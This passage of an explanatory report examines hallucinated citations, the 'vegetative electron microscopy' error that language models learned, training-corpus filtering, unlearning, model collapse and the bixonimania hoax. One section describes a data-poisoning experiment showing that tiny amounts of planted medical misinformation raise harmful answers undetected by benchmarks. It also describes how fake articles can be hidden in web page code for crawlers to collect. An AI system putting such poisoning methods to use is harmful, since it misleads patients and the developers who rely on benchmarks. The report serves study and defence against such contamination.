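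At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers. In late November, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Automatic checks could make that true of new papers, but would not remove the hallucinated references that journals have already published.

### Counts at AI conferences

Many important AI papers appear at conferences, where authors and reviewers know better than most that chatbots make up references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined three leading conferences on language technology, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, scanned most of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed the results.

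| Conference | Papers checked | Papers with a nonexistent reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2024 | 1,561 | 2 | 0.1% |
| ACL 2024 | 2,721 | 7 | 0.3% |
| EMNLP 2024 | 2,954 | 11 | 0.4% |
| NAACL 2025 | 1,929 | 35 | 1.8% |
| ACL 2025 | 4,510 | 86 | 1.9% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 4,167 | 154 | 3.7% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% |

The NeurIPS figure is not strictly comparable, because GPTZero used different software and its own staff checked the results. The figures for the language conferences are minimums, because Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned arXiv or a conference in their own field, and stopped checking a paper once they found one nonexistent work.

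The 53 NeurIPS papers contained a total of 100 hallucinated references, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari classed 66 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. One reference listed the author as "Firstname Lastname", and four had a working link to an unrelated paper, which would satisfy a reviewer who only checked that the link opened.

Conference organisers disagree about what to do. During final checks for the 2026 conference, the ACL chairs used software to flag suspect references, had experts confirm them, and rejected over 100 papers they had already accepted. NeurIPS leaders seemed uncertain how to respond to the 53 papers, according to the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), which asked what one nonexistent reference implies about the rest of a paper.

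Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because an author may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. That is a reason to ask the author before deciding, but it is a weak excuse, because copying an entry without opening the paper is just as careless. The case for a penalty is strongest where the references are the evidence, as in a literature review. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that fake references in such work may count as misconduct under US federal rules.

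### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

Some invented authors appear often. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked 20 models to make up experts, with 30 prompts of each type per model. Claude Sonnet 4 named the expert Elena Vasquez in 66% of its responses. When the prompt asked for a pair, 23% of the responses included both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne 93% of the time, often with Lena Petrova, while the GPT models favoured Elara Voss. Later Claude models use Elena Vasquez much less, so the names can be used to roughly date a text.

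The researchers then searched for these names online. On ResearchGate, a networking site for academics, they found 436 publication records with no traceable author. One profile listed 35 papers on subjects from oil refining to farming. Some named Elena Vasquez as a co-author, and one named both her and Aris Thorne. Those two names come from rival companies' models, so whoever produced the paper with both names probably used more than one chatbot or copied names from elsewhere.

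They found far more on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, where anyone with a free account can upload a document and get a DOI. There, 1,655 records were listed as articles from two journals that do not exist. The listed publication dates ranged from 2020 to 2023, but the DOI registry's timestamps show that nearly all the records were registered in March and April 2026. The most frequently listed author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers.

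The false journals and dates are strong evidence that the records are fraudulent. The names alone would not be, because there are certainly real people called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Brzozowski told Maiberg (2026), in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, that the names may also become less reliable for identifying a particular model as models train on web pages already full of them.

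These records also make it less useful to check whether a cited work exists. A reference to one of the 1,655 has a working DOI, so reference-checking software may well accept it.

### From 17% to 0.14%

In a January 2026 preprint, İlter reported that at least 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced to any paper. After a reader asked how that figure related to the preprint's breakdown of the failures, he rechecked his data and withdrew the result. The corrected version from November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), puts the rate at 0.14%.

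The first version extracted the references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear. If a DOI ran into the text after it, the program read both as one identifier, which did not work. It also mistook pieces of tables for references, and in 16 of the 50 papers it found no references.

For the second version, İlter used the source files for the papers' PDFs. They contained 9,281 references, including 9,012 to scholarly works that he could check. Software confirmed most of these, and he reviewed the doubtful ones by hand with help from an AI assistant, finding 13 works that do not exist. In the first version, he had labeled 939 citations phantoms. Of these, 652 were to real works that the software now confirmed, and 208 matched no reference in the source files. None of the 939 was among the 13 nonexistent works.

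Nine of the 13 mixed real and invented details. One gave the correct arXiv number for Self-Refine, a well-known paper, so anyone who checked only the number would have approved it, but it listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title.

The new estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%, but the real uncertainty is larger. The formula treats every reference as independent, and 11 of the 13 nonexistent references were in two papers. Four affected papers are also too few to contradict Zhao's finding that hallucinated references are thinly spread. Zhao's estimate for arXiv, 0.39%, is higher than İlter's but much closer to it than to 17%.

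Nearly all references are real, so any detector needs a very low false alarm rate for most of its flags to be correct. Suppose 0.14% of 100,000 references are hallucinated, and a program catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It will flag 140 hallucinated references and about 1,000 real ones, so only 12% of its flags will be correct. For 91% to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 7,000 real references.

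Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five current tools on 71 real references and 33 problematic ones. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the real references, and the one with the fewest false alarms missed 15 of the problematic ones. Even at the lowest false alarm rate, an honest paper with 40 references would have about 11 wrongly flagged. The references came from only three documents, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

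Larger studies have had the same problem. Sakai's software flagged 2,950 conference papers, but manual checks confirmed a nonexistent reference in only 295. About 5% of papers with one flagged reference had a nonexistent one, compared with 77% of papers with four or more. *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that ICLR, another large AI conference, reported a significant false alarm rate when it screened its 2026 submissions.

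Some references look wrong because the database is wrong. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference on computing education, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references whose authors did not match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the largest group, the printed paper was correct and the publisher's data were wrong. The researchers still confirmed 17 hallucinated references at the 2026 conference, up from three the year before.

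The better studies allow for these errors. Zhao and colleagues subtract them, which works as long as the error rate stays constant, and the Lancet audit measured them on a sample. Neither method can establish whether an individual author is at fault. That requires somebody to search for the cited work by title, author and venue, and to distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.

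Even a perfect check would establish only that a cited work exists. Zhao and colleagues think authors more often cite a real paper for a claim it does not support than cite a paper that does not exist, and no software can yet reliably detect this misuse of real papers. A reader has to open the paper and compare it with the claim. Citations in government documents need the same check, and some of those documents have cited works that do not exist.

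## "Vegetative electron microscopy": an error that models learned from papers

Chatbots make some errors as they write, such as inventing references, and repeat others from the text they trained on. The best-documented example of a repeated error from scientific papers is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names a technique that doesn't exist. The real technique is scanning electron microscopy, which sweeps a beam of electrons across a sample to form a highly magnified image of its surface. Biologists use "vegetative" to describe plant growth, or bacteria that are growing rather than dormant.

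### Two columns and one dot

In November 2022 a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus reported on PubPeer that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in a paper published that year. Alexander Magazinov, one of the three researchers who named tortured phrases, then found it in several more papers, most of which had authors from Iran. He guessed that it came from a 1959 article in which "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right (Retraction Watch, 2025). Software that reads a scanned page straight across both columns joins the two.

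Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found the erroneous phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in the digitised text of two 1950s papers from *Bacteriological Reviews*. The phrase does not appear in the printed papers.

The scans do not explain all the later papers. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3, the first model known to produce it. Snoswell and colleagues think these two contain a translation error. In Farsi, "scanning" is *robeshi* and "vegetative" is *royashi*, and the written words differ by a single dot. If a typist or software gets the dot wrong, the phrase translates as "vegetative electron microscopy".

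By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase, which had become more frequent in the 2020s. Magazinov suggested that an AI model had picked it up from the 1959 page and put it into machine-written text, which a network of Iranian fraudsters then copied from paper to paper. The Farsi explanation seems better for most of the 22, because a model that had learned the phrase would produce it for authors anywhere, whereas only people working from Farsi would make the dot error. Copying between papers could then have spread the phrase without any AI. Nobody has published evidence that a chatbot wrote the phrase in any particular paper.

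### Retract, correct or defend

Three publishers dealt with the phrase differently. The odd wording had led the Russian chemist to a paper on breaking down ibuprofen in wastewater, published in Springer Nature's *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*. Nicholas Wise, a research-fraud investigator at the University of Cambridge, matched the paper to a Farsi advert on Telegram offering places in the author list. Springer Nature retracted it in 2024, citing compromised peer review and irrelevant references as well as "nonstandard phrases".

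MDPI corrected a different paper, changing the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" and removing irrelevant citations. Elsevier at first defended a February 2024 paper in *Industrial Crops and Products*, telling Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief regarded the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The paper was about cellulose that bacteria make from date syrup, which is not a vegetative structure. Its senior author was an editor at the journal. Elsevier later corrected the wording, according to Snoswell and colleagues.

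A correction is the right remedy if the authors did the microscopy and a translator made the mistake. The publisher can check by asking for the microscope's original image files. Without that check, changing the wording only makes a possibly fake paper harder to find, because the Problematic Paper Screener now searches for the phrase.

### Giving a model the start of the page

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for a phrase. Snoswell and colleagues instead gave each model a snippet from the 1950s papers and looked at how it continued the text. A model that had trained on the badly scanned page should tend to produce the nonsense phrase, while one that had not should tend to produce something sensible, such as "vegetative cells".

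BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) did not produce the phrase. GPT-3 (2020) consistently produced it, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. In a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all gave the phrase and were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

These completions are good evidence, though not quite proof, that the later models learned the phrase somewhere. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) documents rare cases in which a model completes a passage word for word without having trained on any of its word sequences. That seems unlikely here, because the phrase makes no sense and several models produced it.

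How the phrase got into the models is much less certain. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and named Common Crawl, a huge free collection of web pages, as the "most likely" source. They could do this only because OpenAI had listed Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper, as Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Freethink in *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*.

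Common Crawl was the largest new source of training data for GPT-3, but OpenAI also added two collections of books whose contents it did not describe. GPT-3 is also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more of the rare passages in their training text, so GPT-2 might have been trained on the phrase without memorising it. *Incident 1044* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, appropriately lists contamination from Common Crawl only as a possible cause.

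The test measured whether the models had learned the phrase, but not how often chatbots would write it in ordinary use. Its prompts were snippets of the old article, which are strong cues for the rest of that article. An author who asks a chatbot to describe how they photographed a nanoparticle gives it no such cue, and "scanning" is far more common than "vegetative" before "electron microscopy".

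All of these models are now old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, and their developers have replaced them several times. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on current models. Newer models have probably also trained on articles that explain the mistake, so they might correctly call the phrase nonsense when asked directly but still use it to complete the old page.

This phrase does little damage, since anyone in the field can tell what the author should have written. It is useful as a tracer because it is unique and meaningless. If a model had learned a wrong dose or percentage from a bad scan, the output would look like any other number, and no search would find it. Freethink similarly notes that the test can trace only errors that somebody has already noticed.

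### How papers get into training corpora

A training corpus is the collection of text a model learns from. Scientific papers enter it by several routes, including in bulk from archives such as PubMed Central and arXiv. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues described an early open corpus of 825 gibibytes built from 22 smaller collections, many of them academic or professional. It was used to train GPT-J, the open model that had worried Cabanac because it was trained on papers. EleutherAI, the group that built the Pile, says in its blog post *The Common Pile v0.1* that PubMed is now a standard data source.

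The group's newer corpus, described in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), follows the same practice with openly licensed text, and its 30 sources include research papers. An open license does not indicate whether a paper is reliable. The Lancet audit found thousands of nonexistent references in PubMed Central's open-access papers.

More text comes from the web. Common Crawl collects publishers' pages, authors' personal sites, student repositories and blog posts, so one paper can enter a corpus several times in slightly different forms. Developers can also buy text from publishers, a business that Maxwell promoted to Congress. Developers of commercial models usually keep secret how much they use from each source, so the open corpora give the clearest view of current practice.

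### What filters remove

Developers have always discarded much of the text they collect. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept pages from Common Crawl that resembled a reference set of better writing, and removed near-duplicates. This kind of filter is good at excluding spam and broken pages, but a scanned article from a bacteriology journal and a paper from a paper mill both look like text it should keep.

Other filters look for scanning errors. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a 3.1-billion-word corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, reports results from four such tests. They look for a stray symbol inside a word, a digit attached to a letter, a capital in mid-word, and a word of four or more letters without a vowel. The tests flagged 1.83% of the scanned words and 0.26% of the words in a clean, transcribed collection, where nearly all the hits must be false alarms. Subtracting the second rate from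 the first gives a true corruption rate of about 1.57%.

The bad words were spread too thinly to make any document mostly noise, so the developers removed only the faulty lines. None of the four tests would catch "vegetative electron microscopy", because each word in it is spelled correctly.

A tool that uses the context around words has a better chance of catching such errors. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes one, a small language model trained on about 1,000 documents in which people had marked the scanning errors. It identifies individual wrong words, whereas an earlier tool only scored the quality of whole documents. But it is slow to run on the very large corpora that need it.

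Developers can delete every page that contains a known bad phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also delete articles like theirs, which explain the error. A better rule might spare text that quotes the phrase or discusses it as a mistake, though writing such rules for each of the screener's 8,000-plus tortured phrases would be a lot of work. Dropping papers that contain at least five of these phrases would be simpler and would lose few genuine papers.

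It is far easier to filter a whole subject out of training data than to filter out only the falsehoods about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on text from which they had removed medical content. This greatly reduced the models' medical ability with little downside, and removing individual tokens (words and word fragments) worked better than removing whole documents. A classifier used for this only has to recognise that a passage is about medicine. To remove false medical claims, it would have to identify which claims are false, and nobody may know that yet about a newly published fraudulent paper.

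After training a model on a corpus, developers train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that this later stage reduces some errors copied from the corpus, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. People know to look for those errors, but nobody would have thought to write a training example about "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist.

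### Why retractions don't reach a trained model

A publisher's retraction notice changes the page on its own website, but not the training corpus, which was copied earlier, or copies of the paper on sites the publisher doesn't control. The model stores numerical weights that training adjusted slightly for each passage, not a list of papers, so a developer can't look up a paper and delete it. An error that a model fetches while answering, as with the invented disease bixonimania, is a separate problem because a developer can block the web page.

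The median delay between publication and retraction is about two years, so a developer who removes every retracted paper before training will still include most of the recent papers that publishers are going to retract. The developer could use Retraction Watch's database to exclude those papers when training the next model, at least where the copies in the corpus have DOIs. Stray copies from the web often have none.

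Even a perfect system for passing on retractions would fail in the case of "vegetative electron microscopy". The 1950s papers are sound, and someone else's software misreading them gives publishers no reason to retract them.

### Misinformation in 0.001% of the text

In an experiment that *Nature Medicine* published in January 2025, Alber and colleagues tested how much bad text it takes to change what a model writes. They replaced a tiny part of the Pile, a training dataset, with AI-written medical misinformation, then compared models trained on the result with models trained on the original. NYU Langone, the New York hospital where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team did the work, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

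*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers. The researchers designed the prompts to draw out bad answers, so ordinary patients' questions might show a smaller effect. More worryingly, the altered models scored as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would have released the altered model without noticing the problem.

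The 0.001% figure can't be applied directly to scientific fraud. The Problematic Paper Screener has flagged about 0.02% of the papers it searches, 20 times that share, but papers are only one part of a training corpus. The flagged papers also cover hundreds of unrelated subjects and often restate true results in garbled words, while the text in the experiment was consistently false and concentrated on chosen medical topics. Paper mills come closest to the experiment when they sell many similar papers on one subject, such as a particular gene in a particular cancer. Nobody seems to have tested how a realistic mixture of mill papers affects a model.

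A deliberate attacker could imitate the experiment more closely. Oermann's team showed how someone might hide fake articles in a web page's code, where visitors wouldn't see them but a program collecting training text would pick them up. One of their examples was an invented study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia.

As a defence, the team checked models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless. This kind of check works on any model, whatever its training data, but it depends on the database being correct and up to date. If a claim entered the database from a paper that has since been retracted, an answer repeating that claim would pass.

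### Trying to remove one claim

Retraining a large model from scratch to remove a few papers would be very expensive. Machine unlearning is meant to get the same effect by adjusting the finished model. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested it on claims from scientific papers in Dolma, an open corpus used to train the OLMo models. One of its three test sets covers 141 claims from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024.

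For each claim, an LLM wrote up to eight questions in several formats, including true-or-false, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank. The researchers split the questions into two sets that asked about the same claims in different words. They then trained the model to stop answering one set correctly and tested it on the other. If the model had lost the claim itself, its scores should fall on both sets.

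The training adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

log p(answer to forget) − λ · log p(answer to keep)

The first term falls when the model becomes less likely to give the unwanted answer. The second falls when it becomes more likely to answer other questions correctly, and λ sets the weight of this second term. Gradient difference, one of the two methods in the table below, is based on these terms. The other, negative preference optimisation, penalises unwanted answers more gently and is meant to avoid badly damaging the model. The figures are the percentage of exactly right answers on the retracted papers, before and after applying each method. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

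| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| OLMo, preference optimisation | 87.9 → 62.8 | 84.6 → 75.1 | 58.8 → 55.2 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 84.6 → 67.9 | 76.2 → 75.4 | 64.8 → 64.7 |
| Llama, preference optimisation | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

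In the first three rows, scores fell by 17 to 43 points on the questions the model had practised on, but by less than 10 points on the others. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings and leave the claim in place. Their figures are more mixed, because in the last row the forgetting did carry over to the other questions, although the model also lost nearly 14 points on general knowledge.

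OLMo is another exception when the two question sets swap roles. Gradient difference then cut its score on questions it had not been trained on from 87.9% to 54.9%, while its MMLU score fell by less than 3 points. But its score on questions about earlier papers that the retracted ones cite fell by 19 points, so it had also lost some valid science, and overall no method removed the claims cleanly.

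The high starting scores do not show how much a model typically retains from a paper, because the researchers kept only questions that OLMo could already answer consistently. Llama also did well on these questions. Either its developer, Meta, trained it on many of the same papers, or a model can answer some of the questions from general knowledge, in which case there was no single paper for it to forget.

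Even if a method for removing retracted claims from a model worked, it might not be the right one to use. A retracted claim is not always wrong, and sound studies may support it. A doctor who asks about a retracted trial would be better off with a model that can report the retraction than with one that has no information about the trial. Making that possible requires adding text about retractions, which is much easier than removing claims.

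### Model collapse is a different problem

People often mention learned errors together with model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train on the output of earlier models. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one. The rare parts of the original data disappeared first. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

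"Vegetative electron microscopy" survived in GPT-3 because the model retained a very rare string of words, the kind of string a collapsing model loses. A learned error can also come from a bad scan, without any model-written text.

Synthetic text, meaning text written by a model, can still pass on errors. A model that has learned a nonsense phrase may write it into text used to train the next model, which may inherit the error even if it otherwise works well. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Freethink that he expects such problems to grow.

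Model collapse depends on whether the original training data is kept. Shumailov and colleagues mostly replaced it with the output of each generation of models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers are more likely to add new text to the old, and that this avoids collapse.

The simplest case is a model that only has to estimate an average. Give it T real measurements with variance σ², and the variance of its estimate is σ²/T. It then produces T synthetic measurements scattered around its own estimate, and the next model averages those alone. The second estimate keeps the first one's error and adds a new one of the same size. After n rounds the expected squared error is:

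n · σ²/T

This grows without limit. If each model instead averages all the data so far, the newest batch is only half of the total in round two, a third in round three and 1/i in round i. Its error shrinks by the same factor, and the square of it by 1/i², so the total is:

(σ²/T) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the same sums apply to linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. When they trained small neural networks, including language models, replacing the data made the networks steadily worse, but adding to it did not.

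A bounded error is only modestly reassuring, because more real data would have reduced it. In the averaging example, n batches of real measurements would have cut the error to σ²/(nT), an improvement lost by using synthetic batches instead. *Strong Model Collapse*, a 2025 conference paper by Dohmatob and colleagues, found a similar problem in a regression setting, where a small fixed share of synthetic data could stop larger training sets from producing better models.

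Others think the danger is overstated. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that researchers use "model collapse" in eight senses, and that the most alarming forecasts depend on conditions developers can avoid, such as throwing away real data. The mathematical results also depend on the assumption that nobody checks the synthetic text. Developers now generate training text deliberately and can keep only what passes a test, such as solutions to math problems that reach the right answer.

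Scientific papers are harder to sort in this way. Papers from the 2020s add to the older literature in a corpus rather than replacing it, which favours the bounded case. Most LLM-assisted papers also report work that people did, so they are not synthetic data in the sense of these experiments. But there is no quick test for whether a reported experiment took place. A developer who trained only on papers from before November 2022 to avoid chatbot text would still include the 2017 and 2019 papers that contain "vegetative electron microscopy".

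## Bixonimania: an invented disease in AI answers and in a journal

In March 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, deliberately put an error online, whereas "vegetative electron microscopy" had got into language models by accident. She and her team invented bixonimania, a skin disease of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and then asked chatbots about it.

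Osmanovic Thunström lectures to students in medicine and psychology and had noticed how few people, even in AI, understood where language models get their information. She told Feltman in the Scientific American podcast *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted an example she could trace from its first mention online to a chatbot's answer. According to the Argentine newspaper La Nación (2026), she picked a name ending in "mania", a psychiatric term, so that any doctor would see it could not be an eye condition. She also consulted doctors and patients beforehand to keep the risk of harm low.

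### Two blog posts and two preprints

The team published two posts about the disease on the blogging site Medium on 15 March 2024. Two papers followed on Preprints.org, a free server run by the publisher MDPI. The server received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), which describes a clinical trial, went online on 6 May after only two days.

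None of these authors exists. Google Translate renders the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "the Lying Loser", and the trial's subtitle calls its method an "r-BS design". The trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals". Its funders included the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, and the University of Fellowship of the Ring. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, at least one of the papers included the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

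A reader who missed every joke could still have found serious faults in the trial:

- The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red.
- Before the trial started, the exposed group already rated their eyelids three points pinker than the control group did on a ten-point scale. Three points is also the rise that the paper attributes to the light.
- Two of the references are to articles from 2023 with "bixonimania" in their titles, though Osmanovic Thunström's team only introduced the word in 2024.

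However, most of the warnings are in the body of the papers. The trial's abstract has one joke, about patients with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z" (the real scale runs from I to VI). The machine-learning paper's abstract has none. It reports a detector with 92% accuracy and a disease that affects about 1 in 90,000 people, and only the odd wavelengths might make a specialist suspicious. A person or program that read only this abstract had little reason to doubt it.

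### What the chatbots answered

| System | When | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | April 2024 | "indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition" |
| Google Gemini | April 2024 | caused by too much exposure to blue light |
| ChatGPT | April 2024 | advice on whether a user's symptoms might be bixonimania |
| Perplexity, an AI search engine | after the preprint | affects one person in 90,000 |
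| ChatGPT | March 2026 | "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" |
| ChatGPT | a few days later | a real disease |

Smithsonian magazine and La Nación report the answers from 2024, and Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports those from 2026. All three draw on an April 2026 *Nature* article. La Nación also reports that Copilot later said bixonimania was not yet a widely recognised diagnosis and that Perplexity called it an "emerging term". The newspaper counts both as scepticism, but a patient would probably take either to mean that the disease exists.

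Some of the answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Patients would ask the second kind, because they would never have heard the name. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that when she described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses.

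OpenAI said its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. Google said Gemini advises people to consult professionals about sensitive matters. In these responses, neither company explained how a paper that listed Sideshow Bob, a character from The Simpsons, as a funder could support a medical answer.

### Learned in training or fetched from the web?

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the disease reached the models through Common Crawl, the collection of web pages that Snoswell and colleagues suspected in the case of "vegetative electron microscopy". OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, also attributes the false answers to training data, and to the way the chatbots generate their answers. An AI system wrote that entry, and the OECD does not present it as its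 official view.

The dates make training an unlikely explanation for the first answers. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024. It is a weak source, but Smithsonian magazine also places the answer in April. That date is 29 days after the blog posts and 13 days before either preprint was online. It takes many months to collect text, train a large model on it and prepare the model for release. But Copilot searched the web as it answered, and a search for such a rare word would have found the blog posts.

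Perplexity also answers from web searches, and its figure of one in 90,000 matches the one in the machine-learning preprint's abstract, so the figure almost certainly came from retrieval. The evidence that ChatGPT's answers came from retrieval is weaker because none of the accounts gives their exact date or settings. By 2026, models may well have trained on pages about bixonimania too, so the timing of an answer no longer helps distinguish retrieval from training.

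A third possibility is that a chatbot had no information about the disease and answered as if it were real. "Intriguing and relatively rare" would fit any obscure name. Gemini's answer is more specific, but the cause it gave could have come from a question that mentioned blue light.

A control condition would have separated these explanations. The researchers could have coined two equally silly names, published papers on only one, and asked about both many times, with web search on and off:

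- If a chatbot described both diseases, it was playing along.
- If it described only the published one, and only with search on, it was retrieving the papers.
- If it described only the published one even with search off, it had learned it in training.

The published accounts include no such comparison. They also omit how many questions the team asked and how many of the answers mentioned bixonimania, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the case. ChatGPT reversed its answer within a few days, so a single quoted answer proves little. The experiment does show that a crude fake could get into the answers of several leading chatbots within weeks. It cannot show how often this happens with ordinary bad papers, which contain neither jokes that give them away nor a unique word to search for.

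Nor can anyone repeat the test with the same name. A search for "bixonimania" now finds articles about the hoax.

### One sentence in *Cureus*

On 27 November 2024, *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal published by Springer Nature, published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of dark circles under the eyes in 250 patients at a hospital in Mullana, India. In the discussion, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" (POM is periorbital melanosis, the medical term for dark circles) and wrote that research into its mechanism was under way. They cited the preprint about the trial, and their reference list gives its full title, including "r-BS design".

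The preprint probably appealed to them because a disease caused by screens would help explain a pattern in their own patients. Those with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time, and those with severe ones 6.6 hours. They would have found the made-up participants if they had read as far as the trial's second paragraph on study design. Smithsonian magazine reasonably concludes that scientists who cited the preprints had not read them. It is not known whether a chatbot suggested the reference, and an ordinary web search could have found it just as easily.

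*Cureus* retracted the study on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication and only after *Nature* contacted the journal. The notice, which Tangermann quotes, refers to "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". That reason does not concern the measurements of the 250 patients. A correction deleting the sentence would have left the rest of the paper as reliable as before, although an editor might fairly wonder what else the authors had not checked.

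This was a severe penalty compared with the Lancet audit, where publishers had done nothing about nearly all the papers. Publicity probably explains the difference. Preprints.org withdrew the trial on 10 April 2026, three days after the *Nature* article, after the trial had been online for nearly two years. The reason given in the withdrawal notice for *Bixonimania* was "fabricated and non-authentic content".

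Osmanovic Thunström thinks the *Cureus* paper made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because they could now find it in a peer-reviewed journal. This is plausible, but she gave no before-and-after figures. The same process would work for a less absurd claim. If a journal article repeats a claim from a preprint, a search tool then finds two sources when there is really only one.

### A fake trial in an AI-assisted review

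Besides chatbots, researchers and policy analysts use AI tools that search the literature and write a summary with citations. If someone had asked one of these tools in 2025 whether blue light from screens discolours the skin, the tool could have found the bixonimania trial and cited it in its summary.

**Search.** The tool typically turns the question and each abstract in its index into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the abstracts by how close their numbers are to the question's. This finds relevant papers that use different words, but the ranking doesn't reflect whether anyone did the research. The trial would rank very high because the team wrote it about exactly this subject. Paper mills have the same advantage if they write about popular topics.

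During screening, a model compares each abstract with the entry criteria, such as "randomised trial in adults, with a control group". The trial's abstract meets them all. In a conventional systematic review, two people usually screen separately and compare their decisions, but they would probably let it through too if both read only the abstract.

**Extraction.** The model copies details such as the sample size and results into a table. For this trial, it would record that pigmentation rose by 15% in the exposed group and by less than 2% in the control group. These figures match the paper, so the entry would pass a test of extraction accuracy. In a careful review, someone also assesses the study's quality at this stage, often with a checklist. The trial would do well because it reports computer-generated randomisation and data collectors who did not know which group a patient was in.

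A model reading the full text at this stage would come across the phrase "made-up individuals". It would probably recognise the problem if asked whether the study was real, but an instruction to extract sample sizes does not include that question.

In the synthesis step, the tool combines the table into a paragraph or a pooled estimate, and warnings tend to disappear. A sentence such as "a randomised trial found a 15% increase" omits that the trial was reported in an unreviewed preprint, so the reader has to follow the citation to find out. If the tool had also retrieved the *Cureus* paper, it might have presented the preprint and the paper as independent support.

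### Asking models which papers journals have retracted

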